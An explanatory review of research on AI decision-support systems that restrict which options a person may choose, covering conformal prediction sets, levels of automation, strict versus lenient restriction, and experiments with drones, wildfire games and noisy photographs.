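# Restricting human choices in AI-supported decisions: effects on joint accuracy and on autonomy

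## What it means for an AI system to restrict a choice

Decision-support systems are computer programs that help people make decisions, such as which diagnosis fits a scan or whether to grant a loan. Most give advice, which the person can accept or reject. Some also remove options, so the person can choose only from those that remain. Researchers have begun to test whether this restriction improves people's decisions and how it affects their sense of control.

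Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, describe one such screen. A delivery drone flies itself while a person watches its camera feed and sensor readings. The drone is heading for some trees. A signal sounds, the video disappears, and six buttons come up: fly higher, fly lower, fly left, fly right, land immediately, land at a particular spot. Four of the buttons are grey, because the AI does not recommend those actions, and the person cannot select them. That leaves two, and seven seconds to pick one. Flying higher clears the trees. (Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks*, give the published account of the same experiment.)

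The two live buttons make up the *option set*, the options a person can still select after the AI has removed the others. Other participants in the experiment had one, four or all six buttons to choose from, and the simulated AI never removed an action that would have saved the drone. A real system may remove the correct option. Its *coverage* is the share of cases in which the option set contains the correct option.

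Under *strict restriction*, as on the drone screen, the person must choose from the set of options the system leaves open. Under *lenient restriction*, the system shows the set and encourages the person to use it, but accepts any other choice. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, built both kinds of system for a task in which people identify what a picture shows, and they define strict restriction formally. *Y* is the full list of options, and *C(x)* is the set the system leaves open, given its information *x* about the case. Restriction is strict if the probability that the person chooses an option in *Y* outside *C(x)* is zero. So if the right answer is outside *C(x)*, the person will get the case wrong, however much they know. Lenient restriction lets people correct the AI's mistakes when they spot them, but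 it also lets them reject the set when they only think they have spotted a mistake.

How tightly to restrict the choice is a separate decision, and a designer can make the tightness adjustable. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) does this in a game about fighting wildfires, where the player picks one burning tile of a map at each step. An AI agent scores the possible choices, and the system rescales the scores so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0. It keeps every tile whose score is within a distance ε of the best and fades the rest, which the player then cannot select. It also adds a small random boost to every score but the top one, which makes it easier to search for a good value of ε. Suppose four tiles score 1, 0.9, 0.4 and 0. Leaving the random boost aside, the player chooses between two tiles if ε is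 0.2 and between three if ε is 0.7. The player can select any tile if ε is 1, but only the top-scoring tile if ε is 0, which leaves nothing to decide. Straitouri and colleagues call what ε controls the "level of human agency", meaning how much choice the player has, not how the player feels.

### Accuracy, and how the choice feels

*Joint accuracy* is the share of final decisions that are correct when a person and an AI work together. In the drone experiment, it is the percentage of chosen actions that save the drone. A round counts as wrong if the participant doesn't choose within the seven-second limit.

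Joint accuracy can be high even if the person contributes nothing. To test whether the person contributes, researchers look for *complementarity*, which means that the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. This standard is demanding because a good AI can greatly help someone who performs poorly alone without the pair doing better than the AI by itself. In the wildfire game, which measures points rather than correct answers, players with the system did about 30% better than players without it, but only a little over 2% better than the AI alone.

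*Reliance* is how far a person follows the AI's recommendations, whether they are right or wrong. Ideally, people follow ordinary advice when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. Faas and colleagues cite studies in which people had trouble telling the two apart, and so overrode good recommendations and followed bad ones. Strict restriction takes part of this judgement away from people. The person at the drone screen has to rely on the AI about the four grey buttons and can use their own judgement only on the other two.

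*Perceived autonomy* is a person's own report of how freely they can make their decisions. Faas and colleagues measured it by asking participants to rate their agreement with two statements on a seven-point scale. The first was "I can make decisions about how to prevent crashes independently", and the second, worded in the opposite direction, said that the available actions left the participant hardly able to make their own decisions.

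The *sense of agency*, the experience of causing and controlling one's actions and their effects, differs from the feeling of having a free choice. Someone with only one active button might clearly feel that their click landed the drone, yet report almost no freedom. *The impact of restricting 'what', 'when' and 'how' decisions on experienced agency* (Vernhout, Marien and colleagues, 2026) separates decisions about what to do from decisions about when and how to do it. The grey buttons restrict the "what", and the seven-second limit restricts the "when" for every participant, including those with all six buttons.

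### Advice, defaults, triage and full automation

Several common designs resemble restriction, and small changes to the drone screen are enough to produce them.

If the screen keeps all six buttons active and marks "fly higher", it is giving advice, which the person may ignore. How well this works depends on whether the person knows when to ignore it, and Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez write that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such advice will not make experts less accurate on average. Lenient restriction amounts to advice that lists more than one option.

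Now suppose that "fly higher" is a preselected default, which takes effect unless the person picks something else. The other options remain available, but according to *Determining Interactions*, a textbook chapter on how people use organised collections, people often give a preselected option a cursory check and, if it seems good enough, consider no alternatives. A default may therefore steer as many people as a strict restriction would, although anyone who notices that the default is wrong can still change it.

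In *triage*, the AI handles some drones alone and hands the others to a person, who can choose from all six actions. Under restriction, the person takes part in every decision but has fewer actions to choose from.

Full automation takes the person out of the individual decision. Restriction comes close to this when the option set has only one member, because the person can then only select that option or let the time run out. Some jobs are already close to full automation. Faas and colleagues cite a case study by Strich and others of loan officers whose main task was to type information into an AI-based system and pass its decision on to the applicant. Although the officers formally had no choice to make, they began to manipulate the data they entered to influence the result.

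### Where restriction sits on the levels of automation

Engineers have classified this kind of system since the 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied underwater vehicles that a person steers from a distance. Fully autonomous machines were beyond the technology of the time, so they set out a range of stages from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, developed the idea into a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. The scale is best known in a condensed, ten-level form, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) reprint in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. The right-hand column below applies it to the drone.

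| Level | What the computer does | At the drone screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The person flies the drone by hand |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Six live buttons |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | Two live buttons, four grey |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | A mark beside "fly higher" |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The drone climbs once the person clicks "OK" |
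| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The drone climbs in seven seconds unless the person stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The drone climbs and reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The drone climbs and keeps a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The drone climbs and may or may not report it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The drone flies alone |

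Restriction belongs at level 3, which ranks it as a milder form of automation than a single suggestion at level 4. That ordering is doubtful, because a person who receives one suggestion and may ignore it still has six actions to choose from, while the person with four grey buttons has two. The scale tracks how much of the work the computer does, not how much choice the person keeps. Level 3 also doesn't specify whether the person may go outside the narrowed list, so strict and lenient restriction are both level 3.

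Johnson and colleagues make a related complaint. Fetching options for someone seems like a lesser role than selecting one, but if the machine filters the options and the person has no other way to find out what they were, "who holds the power in this relationship?" The drone screen keeps the grey buttons visible, so the person can at least see what the AI has ruled out. A system that left those four actions off the screen would restrict the same choice, and the person might never notice.

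Some of the trouble comes from the condensing. The original table ran to three pages and set out separately what the human and the computer each do in requesting options, getting them, selecting, approving and starting the action, and reporting back. It also covered only "a single elemental decisive step", not a whole job. Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels.

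Parasuraman and colleagues added a distinction between four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. This distinction fits the drone screen better than the ladder does. The drone's sensors acquire the information, the interface does part of the analysis by highlighting the readings that matter, and the drone carries out whatever manoeuvre the person picks. Greying out buttons automates part of the decision and leaves the rest to the person.

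Two recent schemes have no level for an AI that narrows a person's options. *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, 2025) describes a spectrum with four example tiers: a person deciding unaided, an AI that supplies evidence, an AI that recommends while a person supervises, and an AI that decides. The Human Agency Scale, which *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) applies to a large collection of conversations with AI systems, has five levels, from an AI that handles the task alone to one that cannot function without continuous human involvement. The scale records how much a person contributes, which can be a lot if they choose between two options a hundred times, but it doesn't show whether someone else selected those options.

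### Restriction before AI

This sort of restriction is older than the AI systems that now apply it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez give the example of automated systems that monitor an aircraft's surroundings and prevent the pilot from taking certain actions. Air traffic control has moved more slowly. An undated article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, says that controllers' workstations had nothing comparable to an autopilot, but that decision tools at levels 2 to 5 were starting to appear. A booking site that greys out sold-out dates looks similar on the screen but is a different case, because those dates are unavailable. The drone could have been told to take any of the four greyed-out actions on its screen, and they were blocked only because of the AI's judgement, which can be wrong.

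Researchers who study business software call this idea *system restrictiveness*. Silver (1988), in *User Prescriptions of Decision Support System Restrictiveness*, pointed out that a manager who relies on a decision-support system can follow only some of the possible ways of reaching a decision, although people think of these systems as expanding what a manager can do. Restrictiveness in this sense covers more than removing options. A program that can compare suppliers only by price restricts the manager's thinking even if every supplier stays on the list. Silver suggested that designers might restrict on purpose, and tested whether the same system restricts everyone equally by having people use three systems and rank them from most to least restrictive. The rankings agreed to a significant degree but also differed substantially, so a designer cannot tell from the software alone how restricted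 its users will feel.

Early attempts to use restriction as a tool did not work especially well. *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* studied sales forecasting, where companies let staff adjust a statistical forecast by hand and staff tend to adjust it too often. The software prohibited some participants from making small adjustments, which earlier research had found to waste effort and possibly do harm. These participants made fewer needless adjustments, but they also held back from useful ones and made others too large, and accuracy suffered. Other participants received advice on when to adjust. They often ignored it and, oddly, found it less acceptable than the prohibition. Seow (2011) found that users of a more restrictive decision aid were worse than users of a less restrictive one at identifying items that the aid did not prompt them about.

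These results are stronger evidence against crude restriction than against restriction in general. The forecasting software banned every small adjustment, including those that would have helped, whereas the newer systems score the options for each case. But the experiment shows that people use the remaining options differently once others are removed, and a designer who looks only at the removed options will miss this effect.

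### Fewer wrong options, and less say

Restriction can help because a person cannot pick a wrong option that the AI has removed. If the AI removes mostly bad options, the person faces an easier problem, perhaps with less strain and in less time. The person also no longer has to work out when to trust the AI and when to overrule it about the removed options. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez put most weight on this last point, arguing that when people may choose outside the AI's set, good results depend on their developing a sense of when to do so.

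However, restriction also gives people less say in the decision. Faas and colleagues draw on work psychology, where people with little choice in how they do their job tend to find it less meaningful, and where motivation affects how well and how long people work. If so, restriction could gradually reduce the accuracy it was introduced to improve. They found the opposing effects so hard to weigh that they posed open research questions instead of making predictions. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design rules, *Automation*, address a similar concern. They require that users have an active and meaningful part in running a system at any level of automation, on the grounds that passive users lose track of what it is doing, may respond more slowly in an emergency and may in time lose their skills. These objections all concern performance, so experiments can test them. A person might also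 object to having less say even where restriction leads to better decisions, and no result about accuracy would resolve that objection.

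## How removing options can raise or lower joint accuracy

Under strict restriction, a person can be right only if the correct option is still in the option set, and then only if they pick it. Joint accuracy is therefore the product of two numbers:

joint accuracy = coverage × pick rate

The *pick rate* is how often the person picks the correct option when the set contains it. If the person must choose from the set, their accuracy is the probability that the set contains the correct option multiplied by the pick rate: P(*ŷ* = *y*) = P(*y* ∈ *C(x)*) × P(*ŷ* = *y* | *y* ∈ *C(x)*), where *y* is the correct option, *ŷ* is the person's choice and *C(x)* is the set. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) used this relationship in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* to estimate how accurate experts would be if a system made them choose from a set.

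Suppose a person working alone is right 60% of the time, and the AI's top choice is right 80% of the time. The system leaves two options open, and they include the correct answer 92% of the time (its coverage). If the person picks the correct answer 90% of the time when it is available (the pick rate), joint accuracy is 0.92 × 0.90, or 82.8%, which beats both the person and the AI. If the pick rate is 80%, joint accuracy is 73.6%, which is well above the person's 60% but below the AI's 80%. Joint accuracy equals the AI's when the pick rate is 80/92, or about 87%.

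Out of 100 cases, the AI's top choice is right in 80, its second choice in 12, and neither in 8. Someone who always picks the top choice is right in 80 of the 92 cases where one of the two choices is correct, which gives the 87%. To beat the AI, a person must correct more errors in the 12 cases than they introduce in the 80. A person who corrects seven and introduces four gets 83 cases right. A person who corrects nine but introduces ten gets 79 right, despite fixing three quarters of the correctable errors.

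The two-option set can beat the unaided person much more easily. The full list always contains the right answer, and the unaided person picks it 60% of the time. The two-option set contains the right answer 92% of the time, so it gives higher accuracy once the person picks correctly in more than about 65% of those cases (60/92).

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) describes two hypothetical people to illustrate the range of accuracy possible when choosing from a prediction set. One always recognises the correct option if it is in the set, so their accuracy equals the coverage (how often the set contains the correct option), which is 92% here. The other picks from the set at random and is right 46% of the time. A person who recognised the correct option in the set in about three quarters of cases and guessed in the rest would roughly match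 the AI's accuracy.

### The case for strict restriction

The argument for strict restriction has three premises:

1. The option set usually contains the correct option.
2. People choose better from shorter lists.
3. People cannot tell well when they should go outside the set.

The first two are reasons to narrow the choice at all. Removing options tends to lower coverage and raise the pick rate, and it raises joint accuracy if the pick rate rises by a larger factor than coverage falls. The third is the reason to make the restriction strict rather than lenient.

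### Does the set usually contain the correct option?

A designer can set the average coverage in advance. The usual method is *conformal prediction*, which works with any classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) and a chosen error rate, α. For example, a designer might have a classifier that labels blurred photographs, choose an error rate of 10%, and use a calibration sample of 99 photographs with known labels that were not used in training.

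1. Run the classifier on the calibration photographs. It gives each possible label a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for labels it rates as more likely.
2. For each photograph, subtract the correct label's score from 1. The result, called the nonconformity score, is close to 1 if the classifier was badly wrong.
3. Sort these results from smallest to largest and find the one in position (*m* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where *m* is the size of the sample. Here that is the 90th. Suppose it is 0.85. This is the threshold.
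4. For a new photograph, do the same subtraction for every label and keep those at or below the threshold. In this case, that means every label with a classifier score of at least 0.15.

If the classifier gives a new photograph 0.55 for "dog", 0.30 for "cat", 0.10 for "bear" and less for every other label, the option set is dog and cat. With an error rate of 5%, the threshold would be the 95th result instead. If that result were 0.92, the set would also include "bear". Lowering the error rate never lowers the threshold, so it can add labels to the set but never remove them. The sets are therefore *nested*, meaning each one contains all the sets built with higher error rates.

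The coverage guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the new photograph in with the 99 old ones would make no statistical difference. If so, the new photograph's own nonconformity score is equally likely to come 1st, 2nd or 100th among them. It has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest, and whenever it is, the set contains the correct label. In general, if no two scores tie,

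1 − α ≤ P(*y* ∈ *C*<sub>α</sub>(*x*)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*m* + 1).

This holds however bad the classifier is. A poor classifier simply produces longer sets.

The guarantee holds only on average, over both new cases and the calibration samples the designer might have drawn. With any one sample of 99, the true coverage would typically be within about three percentage points of 90%, and a larger sample would typically bring it closer. The guarantee also assumes that the designer chose α without looking at the calibration sample. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues wanted to tune α for accuracy, so they relied on a different guarantee, which says that with a large enough sample, coverage is very probably within a small margin of the target.

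90% coverage also doesn't mean that each option set has a 90% chance of containing the right answer, although Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, found applied papers that describe it as "personalized". This is the main objection to the premise, because the misses can be concentrated in the cases that matter most. Ding and colleagues built sets with 90% average coverage for a collection of plant photographs. The sets averaged only 1.57 species, but for 421 of the 1,081 species, the set included the correct species less than half the time. These were mostly rare plants, and most of the threatened species in the collection are rare. Setting a separate threshold for each species fixed the problem but produced sets of 780 species on average, too many for anyone to read through. Dividing the classifier's score by how common the species is worked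 better. The average set grew to 2.57 species, and the number of badly covered species fell to 180.

Coverage should therefore be measured separately for each kind of case, and again once the system is in use, since new cases may stop resembling the calibration sample. Perfect coverage would remove much of the difficulty. In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, Paat and Shen (2025) studied several experts who choose from the same set and pool their answers. They proved that restricting the experts' choices raises the group's guaranteed minimum accuracy, but the proof assumes, among other things, an error rate of zero.

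### Do people choose better from shorter lists?

*Choice overload* is the difficulty people have when they face many alternatives. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez cite research on it in psychology and marketing as a reason to expect people to choose better from smaller sets. This support is fairly indirect. Haynes (2009), one of the studies they cite, looked at how difficult and how satisfying people found a decision, and people can choose correctly even when they find the choice difficult.

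Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, found that people were more accurate with AI-generated conformal sets than with sets of a fixed size and the same coverage guarantee. This suggests that a set should be short when the AI is confident and longer when it isn't. Zhang and Kamali (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found that conformal sets had no benefit over simpler displays on easy images but some benefit on images unlike those the AI had learned from, especially when the sets were small. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes earlier work in which large sets seemed to confuse people or slow them down.

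Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez turn the premise into two precise assumptions. Take two nested sets, *A* inside *B*, that both contain the correct option. *Interventional monotonicity* means that, on average, people are at least as likely to be right when the system gives them the smaller set:

P(*ŷ* = *y* | do(*C* = *A*), *x*) ≥ P(*ŷ* = *y* | do(*C* = *B*), *x*).

The "do" marks an intervention: the experimenter imposes the set, rather than observing which sets people happen to get.

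*Counterfactual monotonicity* makes the same claim about each individual decision. Let *u* stand for everything about the person that affects their choice, *v* for everything about the case, and *f*(*u*, *v*, *C*) for the option this person would choose from set *C*. Then, for every *u* and *v*,

1{*f*(*u*, *v*, *A*) = *y*} ≥ 1{*f*(*u*, *v*, *B*) = *y*},

where 1{…} is 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false. In other words, anyone who picks correctly from the larger set would also have picked correctly from the smaller one.

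Suppose 70 people out of 100 would pick correctly from four options, and 80 of the same 100 would pick correctly from two. That fits interventional monotonicity. Counterfactual monotonicity also requires that everyone who would be right with four options would still be right with two. It would fail if ten of the 70 would be wrong with two options and 20 of the other 30 would be right, even though the totals would be the same.

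An experimenter can test the claim about averages by giving different people different sets of options for the same photographs. When Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez did this for groups of photographs, the claim held except where the photographs were so easy that almost everyone was right anyway. No experiment can directly test the claim about individuals, because once someone has chosen from four options, we can't observe what they would have chosen from two with everything else the same. Since the individual claim implies the average one, a failed test of averages would refute both, but a successful test doesn't establish the individual claim.

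The main objection to the premise is that the length of a list may matter less than which wrong options are on it. Suppose an unaided person facing ten options picks the correct one 60% of the time, a wrong option that resembles it 30% of the time, and the other eight 10% of the time in total. Suppose also that removing options doesn't change the person's relative preferences among the rest. If the system removes the eight unpopular options, the person picks correctly 60/90, or 67%, of the time. If it removes only the lookalike, the person picks correctly 60/70, or 86%, of the time, even though nine options remain. Monotonicity doesn't rule this out, because neither list contains the other.

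A standard model of choice, the *multinomial logit*, assumes that removing options doesn't change people's relative preferences among the rest. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption appears to fail in many experiments. The sales forecasters misused large adjustments after losing small ones, which also suggests that people may treat the remaining options differently. A good test would therefore vary which options are removed as well as how many.

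### Can people tell when to leave the set?

Lenient restriction adds a second way of being right:

joint accuracy = coverage × pick rate + (1 − coverage) × rescue rate

The *rescue rate* is how often people find the correct option when the set doesn't contain it. Letting people choose outside the set improves accuracy only if these rescues outnumber the correct picks they lose by leaving the set needlessly. In the worked example, the set misses the correct option in 8% of cases, so a person who rescued half of them would gain four percentage points. If being able to leave the set also cut their pick rate in the other 92% of cases from 90% to 85%, they would lose 4.6 points, and strict restriction would be slightly better. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that people were more accurate under strict restriction in their photograph task.

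Whether that result carries over to other tasks depends on what the person knows that the AI doesn't. A doctor, for example, may learn something in conversation that never reaches the patient's record. Hullman and colleagues point out that if the person has information the AI lacks, probabilities calculated from the AI's information alone will be wrong from that person's point of view. In the extreme case where the person's private information determines the answer and the AI's information is worthless, any restriction can only lower accuracy. If the person has no extra information, Hullman and colleagues expect full automation to give the best decisions.

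This is a problem for strict restriction, because one of the best reasons to involve people is that they may know things the AI doesn't. Strict restriction seems best suited to cases where a person's knowledge helps them choose among the AI's leading options but seldom points to an option outside them. A fair test would compare strict and lenient restriction among people who have information the AI lacks. Photograph tasks are poorly suited to this, because the person and the AI usually see the same picture. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues note that an expert such as a pilot can be restricted in normal operation and still be allowed to switch the system off in extreme circumstances.

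### Finding the best set size

A system that uses conformal prediction still needs an error rate. The threshold is always one of the *m* calibration results, so there are only *m* different systems to compare.

One way to decide which options to show is to predict how well people would do with each possible set. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues start from a table of how often experts working alone confuse each label with every other, and use a multinomial logit model to estimate how often they would pick each label from any smaller set. In simulations, accuracy rose as the sets shrank from the full list, reached a peak and then fell. More accurate experts did best with larger sets. When the expert and the classifier were each 70% accurate, together they reached 87%. The average gain over the expert alone was larger with 100 labels than with ten, as one would expect if there are more wrong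 options to remove. However, the simulated experts followed the same model that the system used to choose the sets.

The other method is trial and error with real people. A standard procedure, *successive elimination*, tries each remaining setting once per round and keeps a running estimate of its accuracy, with a margin of error. It drops a setting when its highest plausible accuracy is below another setting's lowest plausible accuracy. With 120 calibration photographs, the first round alone takes 120 trials.

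Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez speed this up with *counterfactual successive elimination*, which draws conclusions about many settings from a single answer. It starts with the middle setting, shows one person one photograph, and checks the result against the correct label:

- If the person is right, they would also have been right with any smaller set that still contains the correct label.
- If the person is wrong although the set contained the correct label, they would also have been wrong with any larger set.
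- If the set didn't contain the correct label, no smaller set does either, so the person would have failed with all of those.

The first two inferences need counterfactual monotonicity, while the third needs only the nesting of the sets. In the first case, the procedure also counts every smaller set that no longer contains the correct label as a failure. Each answer therefore settles at least about half of the open settings, and the procedure moves to the middle of those left. A round over 120 settings takes about seven trials.

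A search's *regret* is the number of correct decisions lost compared with using the best setting from the start. After *t* of *T* planned trials, expected regret grows at most in proportion to √(*mt* log *T*) for the ordinary method and √(*t* log *m* log *T*) for the faster one, where *m* is the size of the calibration sample. Enlarging the sample therefore raises the faster method's bound much less.

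Much of this speed depends on an assumption that nobody can test. As a check, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez shuffled the recorded successes and failures among sets of different sizes, which breaks the link between smaller sets and better picks. Even when they did this for every photograph, a related search method that makes the same inferences chose a setting with accuracy only 3.8% below the best. The search in the wildfire game does not use this assumption. Small random boosts to the scores ensure that average results change smoothly with ε, so a poor result at one value suggests that nearby values are also poor. Straitouri and colleagues split the range of ε into intervals, test the midpoint of each, discard the intervals whose results are far below the best, and halve the rest.

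### When the AI should remove its own top choice

All of these searches look for the best cut-off in the AI's ranking, so they exclude any set that skips the top option and keeps the next two. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a set can be the best one.

In one example, there are three options, and the AI correctly estimates their probabilities of being right at 40%, 35% and 25%. When option 1 is correct, people choose among all three at random. When option 2 or 3 is correct, they pick it 60% of the time and otherwise pick option 1. They never confuse options 2 and 3 with each other, so every mistake involves option 1.

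| Option set | Coverage | Pick rate | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| 1, 2 | 75% | 55% | 41% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 100% | 49% | 49% |
| 2, 3 | 60% | 100% | 60% |

A conformal predictor that follows the AI's ranking can produce only the first three sets, and the best of them leaves the choice unrestricted. Removing the most likely option cuts coverage to 60% but raises the pick rate to 100%, so high coverage does not guarantee high accuracy. However, people now always fail when option 1 is correct, including in the third of those cases that they would have got right alone.

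De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set is *NP-hard*, so no known method can solve every instance quickly as the number of options grows, and that even guaranteeing a reasonable approximation is hard. They offer a *greedy algorithm* instead. It takes the AI's top option, then its top two, then its top three and so on. From each of these pools it builds a set by repeatedly adding the option that gives the highest estimated accuracy, and it keeps the best set it finds. By the algorithm's own estimate of people's accuracy, this set is never worse than a conformal set based on the same ranking.

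In simulations based on real people's confusions between noisy photographs, greedy sets improved accuracy only modestly over the best conformal sets. On the noisiest images, the simulated expert was right 60.3% of the time alone, 86.0% with the best conformal sets and 87.4% with the greedy ones. In a separate set of artificial tasks, the greedy sets were longer on average but two to three times less likely to contain both the correct label and the label people most often mistook for it. This supports the idea that excluding easily confused labels matters more than keeping sets short. But the greedy algorithm had access to the exact model that generated the simulated choices, and De Toni and colleagues accept that it may do worse with people who don't follow that model.

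### When the AI is almost always right

As the AI becomes more accurate, the person has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to reject by mistake. Suppose the AI's first choice is right in 990 of 1,000 cases, its second choice in nine, and neither in one. If the person must choose between those two options, the right answer is available in 999 cases, and they must pick it in 99.1% of them to match the AI. Even someone who corrected all nine of the errors they could fix would do worse than the AI if they rejected its first choice in ten of the 990 cases where it was right.

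How soon this happens depends on the person. In simulations by Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, a classifier and an expert who were each 90% accurate reached 98% together, but the same classifier reached only 91% with an expert who was 30% accurate. In the wildfire game, the AI was far better than unaided players, yet players did best with ε around 0.1, which still left them some choice. Narrowing the choice to one option is therefore not always best, even when the AI is far better than the person.

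If the AI's top choice is always right, though, a second option can only give the person a chance to make a mistake. Unless the person never makes mistakes, accuracy is then highest when the AI offers only its top choice, and the person contributes nothing to accuracy. Any reason to offer more options must be something other than accuracy.

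## Experiments with an AI that makes mistakes

When an AI makes mistakes, a person choosing from its option set has a chance to correct them. Simulations can't easily show whether people correct more errors than they introduce, because simulated people choose the way the designer assumes. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany therefore ran two large experiments with human participants. In one, people named the objects in noisy photographs, and in the other they fought simulated wildfires.

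### Naming objects in noisy photographs

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez recruited 2,751 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Participants looked at photographs and chose one of 16 labels for each, such as chair, truck or dog. They gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 photographs, or about 71 per person and 162 per photograph.

The experiment used distorted photographs because people can easily tell a bear from an oven in a clear one. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez chose the second highest of the picture collection's four distortion levels, at which people often, but not always, choose the right label. People who could choose from all 16 labels were right 76.0% of the time, which the researchers treat as the accuracy of people working alone.

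The AI was VGG-19, an image classifier with some extra training on distorted pictures, and it was right 84.8% of the time. These figures show what happens when an AI that is more accurate than the person, but still wrong about 15% of the time, narrows the person's choice. They don't measure what AI can do now, since VGG-19 dates from the mid-2010s and a current model might well do better.

The system built its option sets by conformal prediction, calibrated on 120 of the photographs. Labels enter a set in the order the classifier ranks them, so each photograph has at most 16 possible sets. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez divided all the possible sets among 715 questionnaires. Under strict restriction, each question listed only the labels in the set.

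The researchers calculated the accuracy of each possible system afterwards. For a given error rate, they looked up which set the system would show for each of the other 1,080 photographs, and how often people had been right with that set. They therefore needed only one batch of answers to cover every error rate. But the accuracy of the best system comes from separate answers about separate sets, not from a group of people who used that system throughout.

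At a very low error rate, the set contains all 16 labels. Raising the error rate shortens the sets at first. At high error rates, a label needs a high score to enter the set, and for many unclear photographs no label qualifies. The system then offers all 16 labels instead of an empty list. This is closer to triage than to narrowing the options, because people get a single label when the classifier is confident and a free choice when it isn't. At the highest error rates, almost every set is empty, so accuracy returns to that of people alone.

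Between these extremes, strict restriction beat both the people and the classifier. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez give the best score only on a chart, whose scale is marked from 75% to 87.5%, so the peak is below 90%. In the wildfire paper, Straitouri and colleagues count this system among those that achieve complementarity, so its best score is above the classifier's 84.8%. The gain was therefore between about 9 and 14 percentage points over people alone, and about five points at most over the classifier.

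Simulated people did better than real people with a similar system, which De Toni and colleagues simulated on the same photographs at the same level of distortion. Their simulated person was right 77.1% of the time alone and 91.9% of the time with the best conformal sets. The simulation used 800 calibration photographs instead of 120 and never produced an empty set, which may explain part of the gap, but the comparison still suggests that simulations overstate the gains. Consistent with this, people were less accurate when Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez picked the error rate with the older method, which predicts people's choices from a formula, than when they picked it by trial and error on real answers.

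Short sets helped most with hard photographs. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez sorted the photographs into five equal groups by how often people labeled them correctly, and looked only at sets that contained the correct label. In the hardest group, people picked the correct label roughly 30% of the time with the longest sets and roughly 60% of the time with the shortest. In the middle group, the rate only ranged from about 90% to 96%. Both the more accurate half of the participants and the less accurate half benefited.

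A conformal system may not fully benefit from this, because its sets are longest for photographs that are hard for the classifier, and many of these may also be hard for people.

### Letting people leave the set

The lenient version of the system used the same photographs, classifier and sets, but added an "Other" option to each question that let the participant pick a label outside the set. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller had proposed this kind of system in 2022.

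People were more accurate under strict restriction at every error rate that gave competitive results. The two versions led to equal accuracy only at high error rates, where most sets were empty and everyone could choose from all 16 labels.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the result by comparing two counts from the lenient version. The number of times people found the correct label when the set lacked it was consistently smaller than the number of times they missed it when the set contained it.

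However, the word "fail" in their explanation is ambiguous. A person can fail with a good set by answering from outside it or by picking a wrong label inside it. Only the first is specific to the lenient version, because people can also pick a wrong label inside the set under strict restriction. The count includes only answers from outside the set, according to the formula on the chart and the description of the code that Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez released. Slides from their institute, MPI-SWS (2023), label the two counts the advantage and the disadvantage of lenient over strict.

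The count still overstates the cost of leaving. Let *R* be the number of rescues and *D* the number of *needless departures*, where someone leaves a set that contains the correct label. Every rescue is a gain, because the person would have been wrong under strict restriction. A needless departure is a loss only if the person would have picked correctly had they been unable to leave. Suppose this is true of a share *q* of needless departures, and that the "Other" button doesn't affect anyone who stays in the set. Then

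lenient correct answers − strict correct answers = *R* − *qD*.

With 100 rescues and 150 needless departures, for example, the lenient version comes out ten correct answers ahead if 60% of the people who left needlessly would have picked correctly from the set, but 20 behind if 80% would have. So showing that *R* is smaller than *D* isn't enough to explain why the lenient version did worse.

The explanation works best for short sets. If the set contains only the correct label, everyone is right under strict restriction, so every departure causes an error and *q* is 1. With longer sets, people who think none of the labels fits are probably worse than average at picking the correct one, which would make *q* lower. This doesn't affect the main result, because Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also compared the accuracy of the two versions directly.

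There are better reasons to doubt that strict restriction would work best everywhere. Participants had no information the classifier lacked, and they had little practice. Someone who answers about 70 questions has much less opportunity to learn an AI's weaknesses than a radiologist who uses the same system for a year, so a fairer test of lenient restriction would need to run longer.

### Prediction sets as advice

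Other experiments, including those by Cresswell and colleagues and by Zhang and Kamali described in the previous section, have offered prediction sets only as advice. Their results were mildly encouraging, but these experiments compared one kind of advice with another, so they don't show whether people should be free to ignore a set.

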